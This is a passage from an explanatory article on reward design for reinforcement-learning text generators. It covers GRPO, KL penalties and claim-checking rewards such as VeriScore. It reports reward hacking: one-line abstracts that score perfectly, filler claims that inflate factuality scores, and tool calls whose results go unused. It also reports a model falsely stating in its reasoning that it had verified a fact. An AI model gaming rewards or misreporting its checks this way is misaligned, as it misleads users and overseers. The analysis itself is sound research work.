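# Reward signals that require real task completion in automated text generation

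## How a text generator learns from a reward, and how it can earn the reward without the work

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its outputs numerical scores and adjusting the system so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Developers apply it to language models, the systems behind chatbots and automated report writers, after the models have learned to predict text. For written output, the score usually comes from another program, which may be a fixed rule, a model fitted to human preferences, or a second language model with instructions for scoring. The training works only to the extent that the score tracks the work people wanted, and a text can score highly even if that work was not done.

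*ACTG-ARL* (Hu, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) reports a small and unusually clear case of a text generator earning its reward without doing the work. The generator was a language model trained to write synthetic scientific abstracts, as a test of methods for replacing private documents with shareable imitations. Each request listed eight fields, such as the research area, the organism, the kind of experiment and the goal of the study. A second language model filled in the same fields from each generated abstract, and the reward was the share that matched the request. Reinforcement learning raised that share from an average of about 53%, as intended, but it also shortened the abstracts. Real abstracts in the collection average about 300 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Asked for a cellular neuroscience study in fruit flies, the trained model scored 8 out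 of 8 with a single sixteen-word sentence announcing a test of whether synaptic plasticity in fly larvae "is preserved by modulating spatial memory formation".

The sentence earned a perfect score with very little content. The words "We experimentally evaluated" earned the point for laboratory work. "Drosophila" earned one point for the organism and another for reliance on animal replicates, which fly studies routinely use. Another field called for no specific disease, and the sentence satisfied it by not mentioning disease. The sentence gave no method, result or conclusion, but no field required them. Hu and colleagues attribute the perfect score to checking each criterion separately. Over the same training, MAUVE, a statistical measure of how closely a body of generated text resembles a body of real text, fell sharply.

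The abstract-writing model is called the policy, a rule for choosing what to write next. The reward is the number that training pushes the policy to increase, and the grader is the language model that does the scoring. The share of matching fields is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality we want. Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the reward without doing the work it was meant to measure, or while making that work worse.

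The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem using r* for the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and r̃ for the proxy. The reward is misspecified when r̃ fails to rank outputs in the order that r* would. Suppose a full abstract matches six of the eight fields and the one-line version matches all eight. Their proxy scores are 0.75 and 1.0, but a scientist who wanted an abstract would rank them the other way round. Early in training such reversals matter little, because higher-scoring texts are mostly better. Strong optimisation then moves the policy toward unusual texts for which this is no longer true. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

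### One training step

Many recent systems learn by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The policy writes several drafts for the same prompt, the grader scores them, and each draft receives an "advantage", for which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives this formula:

advantage = (reward of the draft − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

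Take four drafts with the invented scores 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.28.

| Draft | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.41 | becomes more likely |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | none |
| D | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.41 | becomes less likely |

Every token in draft A receives the same advantage of +1.41, whether its sentence is useful or useless. The update raises the probability of each of those tokens in its context and lowers the probability of the tokens in draft D. A clipping rule stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved outside a set band, for example 20% either side of its old value. Drafts B and C don't contribute to the update, however good they are. If A is the one-line abstract and B and C are honest full-length abstracts that miss half the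 fields, this step moves the policy toward one-line abstracts, and thousands of further steps can do the same.

Because the advantage is relative, the size of the gap between drafts hardly matters. Scores of 0.54, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.46 produce exactly the same advantages as the table above. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) discusses a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It would give ±0.4 for the original group and only ±0.04 for the near-tie, but it gives less weight to hard prompts on which a draft rarely succeeds. The choice matters when the grader is noisy. In the abstract-writing project, two runs of the same grader over the same texts agreed on 84% of fields. Random noise of this kind tends to cancel over many steps, but a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for longer drafts, does not. When the drafts are otherwise equal, dividing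 by the standard deviation turns even a slight bias into full-sized advantages.

Draft length also matters because standard GRPO averages the update over each draft's tokens. At equal advantage, each token of a 20-token draft carries fifteen times the weight of each token of a 300-token draft. Training therefore reinforces short, high-scoring drafts more strongly per token and penalizes long, low-scoring drafts more weakly per token.

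Hu and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method than GRPO. PPO trains an additional network to predict the score and compares the actual score with the prediction. The difference is probably not important here, since *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that carefully tuned PPO came close to GRPO on mathematics problems. In both methods, the score is the only source of information about the task, so neither method can distinguish a complete abstract from a sentence that mentions the right things.

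### Holding the policy near its starting point

Developers have long added a brake. The KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who defined the underlying measure of distance between probability distributions) charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

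where β sets the price of movement. The account in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the penalty two functions. It keeps the policy among texts of the kind on which the reward model was trained and where the language is known to be sound, and it makes the policy pay for favouring texts that the reference model found unlikely.

A common estimate of the penalty for a single token, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is β times the trained policy's log probability for that token minus the reference model's. The one-line abstract can serve as an example, again with invented numbers. A text ends with a special token. Suppose the reference model would produce that token after sixteen words one time in a thousand, and the trained policy does so nine times in ten. The logarithm of that ratio is about 6.8. With β at 0.01, the penalty for stopping early is 0.07,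 less than the 0.125 that one extra matching field adds to the reward, so the hack still raises the total. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.34, and the hack raises the total only if it gains at least three extra fields.

The same penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, including improvements. This is one reason many recent recipes for training models to reason omit it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large training runs that succeeded without the penalty, and describes it as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a flawed proxy can do without fixing the proxy. That seems right, since nothing in the calculation above lowered the one-line abstract's score.

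The abstract-writing project used a similar remedy. Before reinforcement learning began, Hu and colleagues had the generator write several abstracts for each request and kept the one that matched the most fields. They then trained the generator to imitate these abstracts while also training it to earn the reward, with a high weight on imitation at first that declined over time. The resulting generator matched nearly as many fields as the one trained on the reward alone, and its MAUVE score stayed high. The grader and its eight fields did not change, so the recovery came from the imitation examples.

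### Why text is harder to score than mathematics or code

A program can check the final number in a mathematics problem against a known answer, or run tests on code. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the subject, Wolfe credits much of the recent progress in reasoning models to rewards of this kind. They are harder to exploit than learned rewards, so models can be trained on them for much longer, but they only work for tasks with an outcome that a machine can check.

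DeepSeek's V3.2 model was trained on some tasks that a program can check and others that a language model has to judge. One synthetic task asks for a three-day itinerary from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel or restaurant, and with spending limits that depend on the price of the hotel. Finding a valid plan is laborious, but a short program can verify one. For search tasks, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports a pipeline that generated questions with answers that another model had verified by searching. To better reflect real use, the developers also added requests from their general helpfulness data, which needed a language model to grade responses against lists of criteria.

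Reports are hard to score partly because a good report has no single right version. Older automatic measures counted the phrases a text shared with a reference answer. Wolfe notes that such measures tend to agree poorly with human preferences, since a text can differ from the reference and still be good. Quality also has several dimensions. A report may be accurate but irrelevant, or relevant but badly sourced. A single score has to merge these dimensions, and Wang and colleagues stress that very different texts, such as an honest argument and an invented one, may then receive the same score, which makes them indistinguishable in training.

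Even in mathematics and code, a model can guess the right answer and attach made-up reasoning to it, and checking only the answer will not reveal this. A correct number is still useful to the person who asked for it, but much of a report's value to its reader is in the reasoning and sources.

When no test suite is available, developers use a language model as the grader. Wolfe describes the known biases of these graders, which may favour long answers, answers in a particular position in the prompt, and answers they wrote themselves. They also struggle to judge responses to questions they could not answer. This last weakness is perhaps the most troublesome for research reports, because people tend to commission them on questions they cannot easily settle themselves, and the grader may not be able to settle them either.

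### Cheap proxies and what they invite

Short of judging the work itself, a reward can measure signs that usually accompany it. Five are common, and each invites its own imitation.

- Length invites padding, in the form of repeated statements, elaborate layout and empty phrases.
- Format invites a thin answer with the headings, bullet points and assured tone of a thorough one.
- A count of citations invites citation marks on sentences that the cited pages do not support.
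- A count of tool calls, such as web searches, invites searches whose results play no part in the answer.
- A grader's overall impression invites whatever sways that grader, including agreement with the user's stated opinions and text close to the grader's own style.

The evidence is strongest for length. Wang and colleagues describe work by Singhal and others in which responses grew steadily longer over training. In that work, optimising for length alone accounted for a large part of the apparent gains from standard preference training, which suggests that some of those gains were padding.

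The best account of tool calls is *Proof-of-Use* by Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), which studies research agents, models that search, open pages and then write an answer. The usual reward is a weighted sum of two parts, one for well-formed tool calls and one for a correct final answer. Neither part depends on whether the agent used what the tools returned. Ma and colleagues call the resulting behavior "tool-call hacking". In one existing agent, they found that calls became concentrated on a narrow selection of the available tools as training went on. The evidence on citation counts comes more from logic than from measurement. Checking that each cited page exists among the search results cannot establish that the page supports the sentence.

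Careful writers tend to search more, cite more and write at greater length than careless ones, so these seemed like reasonable proxies for careful work. The correlation holds when people are not writing to score well on the proxies, but it weakens once training rewards the proxies directly.

### What genuine completion means for a text

A writing task is complete when the text's claims are true, they answer the question, the writer found and used the sources, and the required parts are done. Each condition can be tested, although no test is perfect.

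A checker can test truth by splitting the text into single claims and comparing each with retrieved evidence, although this only shows whether the evidence supports the claim, and the evidence may be wrong or incomplete. A grader can test relevance by judging whether each claim helps answer the question, which exposes filler claims that are true but beside the point. Testing the use of sources requires the trajectory, which is the full record of a run, including its searches, opened pages and final text. The record alone is not enough, so Ma and colleagues count an answer as disconnected from its sources if it stays the same after a meaningful change to the retrieved content. Testing completeness requires stating what the task calls for and then checking that the text gives the substance of each part, not merely a mention of it. The one-line abstract failed this test because it mentioned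 every item on the list without reporting anything about them.

A text can satisfy some of these demands and fail the others. A blank page contains no false claims, but it also contains no information. An agent can run a dozen searches, ignore the results, and answer correctly from memory, and a report can cover every required heading with invented figures. A policy can therefore earn a reward that tests only one demand while failing the rest.

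Researchers hold five different views on which test should count most, though many systems combine several tests. Some would reward a text for claims that hold up when checked against evidence. Others would give credit only for statements that the model can trace to material it retrieved and used. A third group would reward completed stages of the work, such as an outline, a productive search or a supported partial answer, instead of scoring only the final text. A fourth would have a grader mark each text against a rubric, a weighted checklist written for that one request. The fifth group, drawing on theorems about hackable rewards, argues that no reward is complete and that training needs safeguards outside the score. The KL penalty is the oldest such safeguard discussed here.

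## The view that the reward should count verified facts

One group of researchers would base the reward on the number of verified facts in a text, because a report is of little use if its statements are false. A program splits the finished text into factual claims, looks up each one and counts those that the evidence supports. Length, headings and a confident tone do not directly increase the reward.

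The case for grading claim by claim is that machine-written text often mixes supported and unsupported claims in the same sentence. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people break biographies written by ChatGPT into single pieces of information. Sentences averaged 4.4 pieces each, and 40% mixed supported and unsupported information. A grader that can only pass or fail a whole sentence or biography loses most of this detail. A count of supported claims can distinguish a draft with two errors from one with twenty, which is the comparison training needs.

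Citations turned out to be a poor substitute for verified facts. Min and colleagues also examined PerplexityAI, a commercial system that searches the web before it writes. It attached citations to 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. The system is old, but a reward for citing would have slightly favored its unsupported sentences.

### How a claim checker works

A claim checker has three stages: extraction, search and verdict. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) built VeriScore, the most relevant checker here, to measure models, and others later turned it into a reward.

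Suppose a draft about Jensen Huang contains the sentence "He founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, which took courage." A language model reads that sentence together with up to three sentences before it, one after it, and the question that the draft answers. It then writes out each verifiable claim in a form that makes sense alone, in this case "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California." It replaces the pronoun with Huang's name, and it omits the remark about courage because its instructions exclude opinions, advice, and fiction.

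The pipeline searches Google for the claim and keeps the title, link and short snippet of up to ten results. A language model then compares the claim with those snippets. It marks the claim as supported only if the evidence backs the founder, the company, the year and the place. A snippet that gave another year would contradict the claim. If no snippet mentioned California, the result would be inconclusive.

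Song and colleagues merge "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single category, "unsupported", for scoring. They did this after human annotators judged 320 claims against the search results for each. The results supported 55% of the claims. Of the 144 unsupported claims, the results contradicted 9, fewer than 3% of the full set, and included evidence both for and against 7. For the other 128, the snippets didn't provide enough evidence to decide.

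Some of those claims may well be true. One draft stated that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and Song and colleagues searched extensively without finding evidence for or against it. Claims that connect two facts also often fail verification. Search results can confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and that he has a reputation as a martial artist, but it's much harder to confirm that the victory "solidified" the reputation. The claims that pass tend to resemble encyclopaedia sentences.

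This flaw is tolerable when ranking models, since it affects every model, but it is more worrying in a reward. Training on these verdicts should push a policy toward statements that a snippet can confirm, and away from the causes, comparisons and judgements that people often commission a report to get.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

FActScore set the pattern in 2023. Min and colleagues defined an atomic fact as a short statement with one piece of information, and scored a text by

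factual precision = supported facts ÷ all facts

A model's score is the average over the prompts that it answers. A fact counts as "supported" only if a named source, here English Wikipedia, supports it, because people may trust different sources and the sources may disagree. The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, but a policy analysis checked against the open web would not. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps all three assumptions.

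In the first human-checked results, 58.3% of ChatGPT's facts and 71.5% of PerplexityAI's were confirmed. Precision fell steeply for obscure people, from 80% to 16% for ChatGPT, and also fell from the beginning of a biography to the end. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues automated it by giving a language model passages from Wikipedia and asking it whether each fact was true. The best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human score.

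That figure is a model's average over many biographies, so facts wrongly marked as supported offset facts wrongly marked as unsupported. ChatGPT judged individual facts more accurately, but most of its mistakes were marking unsupported facts as supported, so fewer of them cancelled out. An accurate average is not enough for a reward, which has to rank a handful of drafts for one prompt.

Min and colleagues also warned that precision does not measure what a text leaves out. One biography of Mary I of England had high precision but never explained how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. A model could also raise its score by stating fewer facts or by declining hard prompts, since declined prompts do not count toward the average.

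SAFE, which Wei and others published in 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added two steps, one to rewrite vague claims and one to discard irrelevant ones. Song and colleagues found that it still extracted nearly everything, including "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV". It also split one statement about the Napoleonic museum at Longwood House into four overlapping claims, so a single fact could count several times. VeriScore instead extracts only verifiable claims. Annotators who compared the two sets of claims preferred VeriScore's about 93% of the time. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which aims to speed up the process, builds on VeriScore because VeriScore covers more subjects than the earlier tools.

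SAFE also introduced a remedy for missing content, which VeriScore adopted. If a text has S supported claims out of C, then

precision P = S ÷ C, recall R = the smaller of S ÷ K and 1, score = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

where K is the number of supported claims expected of a full answer. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that models produced for each kind of task, which came to 32 for one collection of general-knowledge questions. With that value, a perfect answer of three claims scores 0.17, and an answer with 45 of 50 claims supported scores 0.95. Brevity no longer pays, but a short answer now loses marks even when the question needed only a short answer.

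### A reward with three terms

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) made a claim checker part of the training loop in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, work from Meta that first appeared in 2025. They began by comparing two related models on six collections of fact-seeking questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, had an average factual precision of 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code had neglected factual accuracy, so they set out to train for it directly.

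Their reward for a properly formatted draft is

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × [1 if a judge prefers the draft to a reference answer, otherwise 0]

where T is the number of claims that VeriScore extracts and F is the number it finds supported. A draft with the wrong format gets −1. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count.

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a draft makes no claims. It penalizes invention, since each false claim raises T without raising F.

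Rewarding precision alone encourages short responses, because one correct fact is far easier to produce than fifty. The second term therefore rewards detail level, the number of supported claims. It uses a logarithm, so each additional claim adds less reward than the one before.

Both terms can still go up when a draft strays from the question. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and accurate but contained almost nothing about Wildes. The third term is meant to catch such filler. The judge, which is the model as it was before training, writes its own answer to the question, compares it with the draft, and picks the better one.

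Three hypothetical drafts show how the terms interact. Draft A makes a single true claim. Draft B is relevant, has 45 of its 50 claims supported, and wins the comparison with the reference answer. Draft C makes 50 true claims about a different topic. Only B earns the preference bonus. The example sets μ to 0.1 and uses natural logarithms.

| Draft | Plain precision | F ÷ (T + 1) | Bonus | Reward at λ = 0 | Reward at λ = 0.01 | Reward at λ = 0.1 |
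|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one true claim | 100% | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.569 |
| B: relevant, five errors | 90% | 0.882 | 0.1 | 0.982 | 1.021 | 1.365 |
| C: true but irrelevant | 100% | 0.980 | 0 | 0.980 | 1.020 | 1.374 |

Plain precision would rank B last. The full reward ranks B first at λ = 0, though only by 0.982 to 0.980. The filler scores higher than B once λ exceeds about 0.019, and it ranks first at λ = 0.1.

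The 1 added to the denominator prevents division by zero. It also halves the score of the one-claim draft and barely lowers the scores of the longer ones, so the first term already discourages extreme brevity.

The bonus is also small. It offsets about five unsupported claims in fifty, and with a sixth, B would score below C even at λ = 0. Chen and colleagues used the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a lead of 0.002 has almost no effect on the policy. With these weights, the reward hardly distinguishes a good answer with a few mistakes from a flawless answer to a different question. All-or-nothing factuality rewards would penalize B even more, because they give nothing to a draft with a detected error.

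### What each term did in training

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with several versions of this reward. The win rate in the table below is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, a stronger model not used in the training, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's. All figures are averages over the six benchmarks.

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
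|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

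The model in the third row has the highest precision in the table and makes far more supported claims than the original model, so anyone judging by the checker's scores alone would have chosen it. But it also has the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that correct but less relevant general statements had inflated both the precision and the number of supported claims.

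Adding the relevance term to precision lowered precision by less than two points and raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. A heavy weight on detail undid much of that gain, as expected from the worked example.

Chen and colleagues report that a reward for factuality alone led to much shorter answers in their experiments, yet the model trained on precision alone produced more supported claims than the original. The 1 added to the denominator may partly explain why this table shows no collapse into short answers. Irrelevance was the larger problem in these runs.

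They rewarded their main model for precision and relevance and set λ to 0, so the main results come from a reward with no detail term. Before reinforcement learning, they had the original model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 synthetic questions and trained it to imitate the most precise one. They also tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of better and worse answers instead of scoring new drafts during training.

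| Model | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| After imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| After imitation and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| After imitation and GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO nearly matched GRPO on precision, but GPT-4o judged its answers much less helpful, although Chen and colleagues had selected pairs of similar length to keep DPO from learning that shorter answers are safer. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because DPO's preferences were based only on factual precision, while the GRPO reward also included relevance.

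Precision rose on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Precision before | Precision after | Supported claims before | Supported claims after | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.4% | 36.8 | 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.3% | 30.7 | 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% | 79.7% | 30.7 | 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% | 47.1% | 10.3 | 14.8 | 59.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% | 54.8% | 7.8 | 20.2 | 47.1% |
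| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% | 77.1% | 28.3 | 34.3 | 52.8% |

The gains in detail were negligible on LongFact and FAVA and largest on Factory-Hard, a set of questions chosen for difficulty. Factory-Hard also had the largest gain in precision and the only win rate below 50%. The answers to its questions may still have contained some filler, although a win rate so close to 50% is weak evidence of that.

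Training and evaluation used different models to check claims and to judge preference, which guards against a policy that has learned the quirks of one grader but not against weaknesses in the checking method. Both checkers extract claims in the same way and look for support in Google results, so a policy that favored claims that are easy to look up would score higher on both. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that no human verified the answers. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, later trained other models with a VeriScore reward and found gains on some and none on others.

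### Checking against what the model already knows

Searching the web for every claim in every draft is slow, even though Chen and colleagues cut the checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Baidu, moves all the searching to a stage before training. The method judges the model's later answers against the facts that the original model could already state correctly.

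In preparation, the original model answers each training question eight times, with settings that encourage varied answers. A second model extracts the claims, and a third compares each claim with ten documents from a stored copy of Wikipedia and labels it as supported, refuted or undecided. Li and colleagues then remove duplicates and trivia from the supported claims to make a checklist for each question. They also train a small "truthfulness" model on the supported and refuted claims, so that it learns to give any claim a score between 0 and 1 without looking anything up.

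During reinforcement learning, a grader compares each draft with the checklist and sorts the items into those the draft states correctly, those it contradicts and those it omits. Suppose a checklist has 20 items, of which a draft gets 12 right, contradicts 3 and omits 5. Its recall is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.6, and its precision on the items it attempted is 12 ÷ 15, or 0.8. If the truthfulness model gives the draft's claims an average of 0.7, the factual part of the reward, with the weights that Li and colleagues preferred, is

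¼ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.8 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.70

Smaller terms for general quality, length and format complete the reward.

Because the checklist is specific to one question, it partly fills the role that Chen and colleagues give to the judge. Facts about immigration law would appear on a checklist about Leon Wildes only if the original model had also strayed into that subject and the filter for unimportant items had missed them. Scoring against the checklist also penalizes omissions, which a precision score alone does not do.

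Li and colleagues tested the parts of the reward separately on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba. With the truthfulness score as the only factual reward, the model became more accurate by saying less. Its FActScore result rose from 46.8% to 69.6%, but its recall on a set of Wikipedia-based questions fell from 0.661 to 0.369. With the checklist alone, recall rose slightly and precision fell slightly. The preferred mixture reached 61.2% on FActScore and a recall of 0.681.

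On LongFact, a judge preferred the checklist-only run's answers to the original model's 95.0% of the time, although their precision was slightly lower, at 0.672 against 0.685. The answers covered more of the checklist items, and this evidently affected the judge's preference more than the errors did. A preference score can therefore be used to check relevance, but it gives little protection against false claims.

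The advantage of Li and colleagues' combined method over search-based rewards depends on which search-based reward it is compared with. A reward based on FActScore alone did clearly worse. The gap narrowed when they added a count of claims to that reward and started both methods from the same fine-tuned model. On LongFact, the search-based reward then had a combined precision-and-recall score of 0.685, compared with 0.692 for their method, and on Factory the search-based reward scored slightly higher. Much of the benefit of their method seems to come from avoiding the searches.

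The trade-off is that the method is not designed to teach the model new facts. The checklist contains only facts that the original model produced at least once in eight attempts, so any other correct fact earns no recall. The truthfulness model learned from the same narrow set of claims, so it may reject a correct new fact or accept a familiar mistake. Li and colleagues recognise that the approach could reinforce the original model's errors, and they rely on the Wikipedia labels to limit this. They say the restriction is deliberate, because they want a model to express honestly what it already knows.

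That is a sensible aim for a chatbot answering from memory, but it suits a research agent badly, because people use one to find things the model doesn't know. The truthfulness model is also a learned reward, so strong optimisation may lead the policy to make claims that score highly for reasons other than being true.

### Credit for admitting ignorance

Counting supported claims still leaves open what a model should earn when it doesn't know the answer. Consider a question with a single correct answer, and a reward of +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

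2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

The expected reward for answering exceeds the +1 for declining only when p, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than two-thirds. Under the more familiar rule of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, answering has a higher expected reward than declining whenever p is above zero.

| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong scoring: answer | Right-or-wrong scoring: decline | +2/−1/+1 scoring: answer | +2/−1/+1 scoring: decline |
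|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0 | −0.7 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0 | 1.7 | 1 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) build a general argument on this arithmetic in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. A model starts making some false statements when it learns to predict text, before any reward is involved. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer the ones it has barely seen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text occur only once, they predict that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong right after this training.

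Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, but Kalai and colleagues argue that right-or-wrong scoring teaches it to guess. Declining to answer earns 0, while a guess with any chance of being right earns more than 0 on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests reward guessing, even if they also run a separate test for invented facts.

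Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t) points. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A threshold of 0.9, for instance, requires a penalty of 9 points. The +2/−1/+1 scheme is equivalent to setting t to two-thirds. Subtracting 1 from each of its scores gives +1, −2 and 0, and this makes no difference to GRPO, which compares each draft with the group's average.

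Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because no single policy can be best for every hidden penalty. Some school examinations have likewise published the deduction for wrong answers.

The argument establishes the direction of the incentive, but how well a policy can respond depends on whether it can tell its good guesses from its bad ones. Under the +2/−1/+1 scheme, a model that is right 60% of the time and cannot tell which answers are right earns 0.8 on average by answering everything and 1 by declining everything, so training would teach it to refuse all questions. Kalai and colleagues note that the confidence of models trained only to predict text often matches their accuracy, but that later training can disturb this match.

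When Luo and colleagues used existing methods to teach Qwen3-8B to abstain, its average VeriScore result on long answers fell from 65.6 to 30.2. The drop overstates the harm, because VeriScore gives a refusal 0 even when refusing is right. Still, if a model could correctly provide half of what the reader wants, refusing the whole question withholds that half too.

A claim-by-claim reward lets a model leave out one doubtful detail and keep the rest of a draft. Under the first term of Chen and colleagues' reward, adding a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being supported is greater than F ÷ (T + 1), the draft's current score. This threshold is 0.88 for a draft with 45 of 50 claims supported and 0.39 for one with 20 of 50, so weak drafts have more to gain from guesses. Adding a detail term with λ at 0.1 lowers the first draft's threshold to about 0.79.

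Chen and colleagues give an example of this kind of omission. Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the original model named a founder, gave a figure of over 170,000 emergency visits a year and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a staff psychiatrist. The trained model left all of this out and gave the hospital's street address, which the original had omitted. Its chain of thought justified the address by stating, "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before." The model had no search tool and had verified nothing, but the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, and the address was correct.

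## The view that the reward should demand proof of sourcing

A language model can write a true sentence, such as one giving Bellevue Hospital's address, from memory or by luck. A reward that counts true claims gives that sentence as much credit as it would if the model had looked the address up. Some researchers therefore want the reward to require evidence that the model found and used sources.

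*Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how checking only the answer can miss skipped steps. One of its training questions gives a series of clues: a charity that supports three health organisations, a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse", a city of stone buildings that was once a country's capital, its bus station, a highway, and a scenic riverside road that later separated from the highway. The question asks which body took over the road in the early 1970s. A research agent rewarded only for right answers correctly named the St. Lawrence Parks Commission in Ontario, but it had recognised the road from the last few clues and skipped the rest. In its reasoning, it guessed that the city, which is Kingston, might be Ottawa or St. Paul, and did not investigate further.

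The shortcut did no harm on that question. On a harder one, about a spy who helped an Australian journalist research a novel, the same agent wrongly identified the journalist as a well-known American columnist, without any evidence linking the columnist to the spy.

### Four tests of a citation

A reward can ask four things of a citation, each harder to fake than the one before.

| Test | How to check it | Cost | What it leaves open |
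|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Look up the address or identifier | One lookup | The agent may never have seen it |
| The agent retrieved it | Compare it with the record of the run | Almost nothing, given the full trajectory | It may have nothing to do with the claim |
| It supports the claim | Have a grader compare the two | At least one grader verdict per claim | The agent may have known the claim already and found a page afterwards |
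| The answer depends on it | Change the source's content and see whether the output changes | Rerunning part of the agent's work | The source may be false |

A program can run the first two tests without judgement, so writing style can't affect the result. An agent can still pass both by attaching any page from its search results to any sentence. The third test catches this, but it usually relies on a language model as grader, which introduces the weaknesses of such graders.

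*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses existing citations instead of a grader. The agent receives a passage from a published paper with a citation to recover, and has five actions to search, read and choose one of the papers it has retrieved. It receives the full reward if it picks the paper that the author cited, and nothing otherwise. The search results exclude the paper containing the passage because its bibliography would reveal the answer. This method is inexpensive and hard to dispute, but it counts an equally good source as a failure and works only for passages that already have citations.

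### A score for every claim

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a small open research agent to write long answers with citations. Their main reward comes from a rubric, and they add a citation score that applies the first three tests to every claim.

The agent wraps each sourced statement in a tag that carries the identifiers of the retrieved snippets behind it. A program splits the answer into claims and notes which identifiers belong to each. For a claim with citations, a grader reads the cited snippets together and gives two marks:

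- Recall, r, is 1 if the snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they do not.
- Precision, p, is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not.

For a claim without citations, the grader decides whether it needs one. If it does, r is 0, and otherwise r is 1. There is no irrelevant citation to penalize, so p is 1 either way. The two marks combine as

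claim score = 2rp ÷ (r + p), or 0 if both are 0

and the whole answer earns

0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited identifiers that match retrieved snippets

An invented answer of four sentences shows the arithmetic.

| Sentence | r | p | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited, fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cited, partly supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
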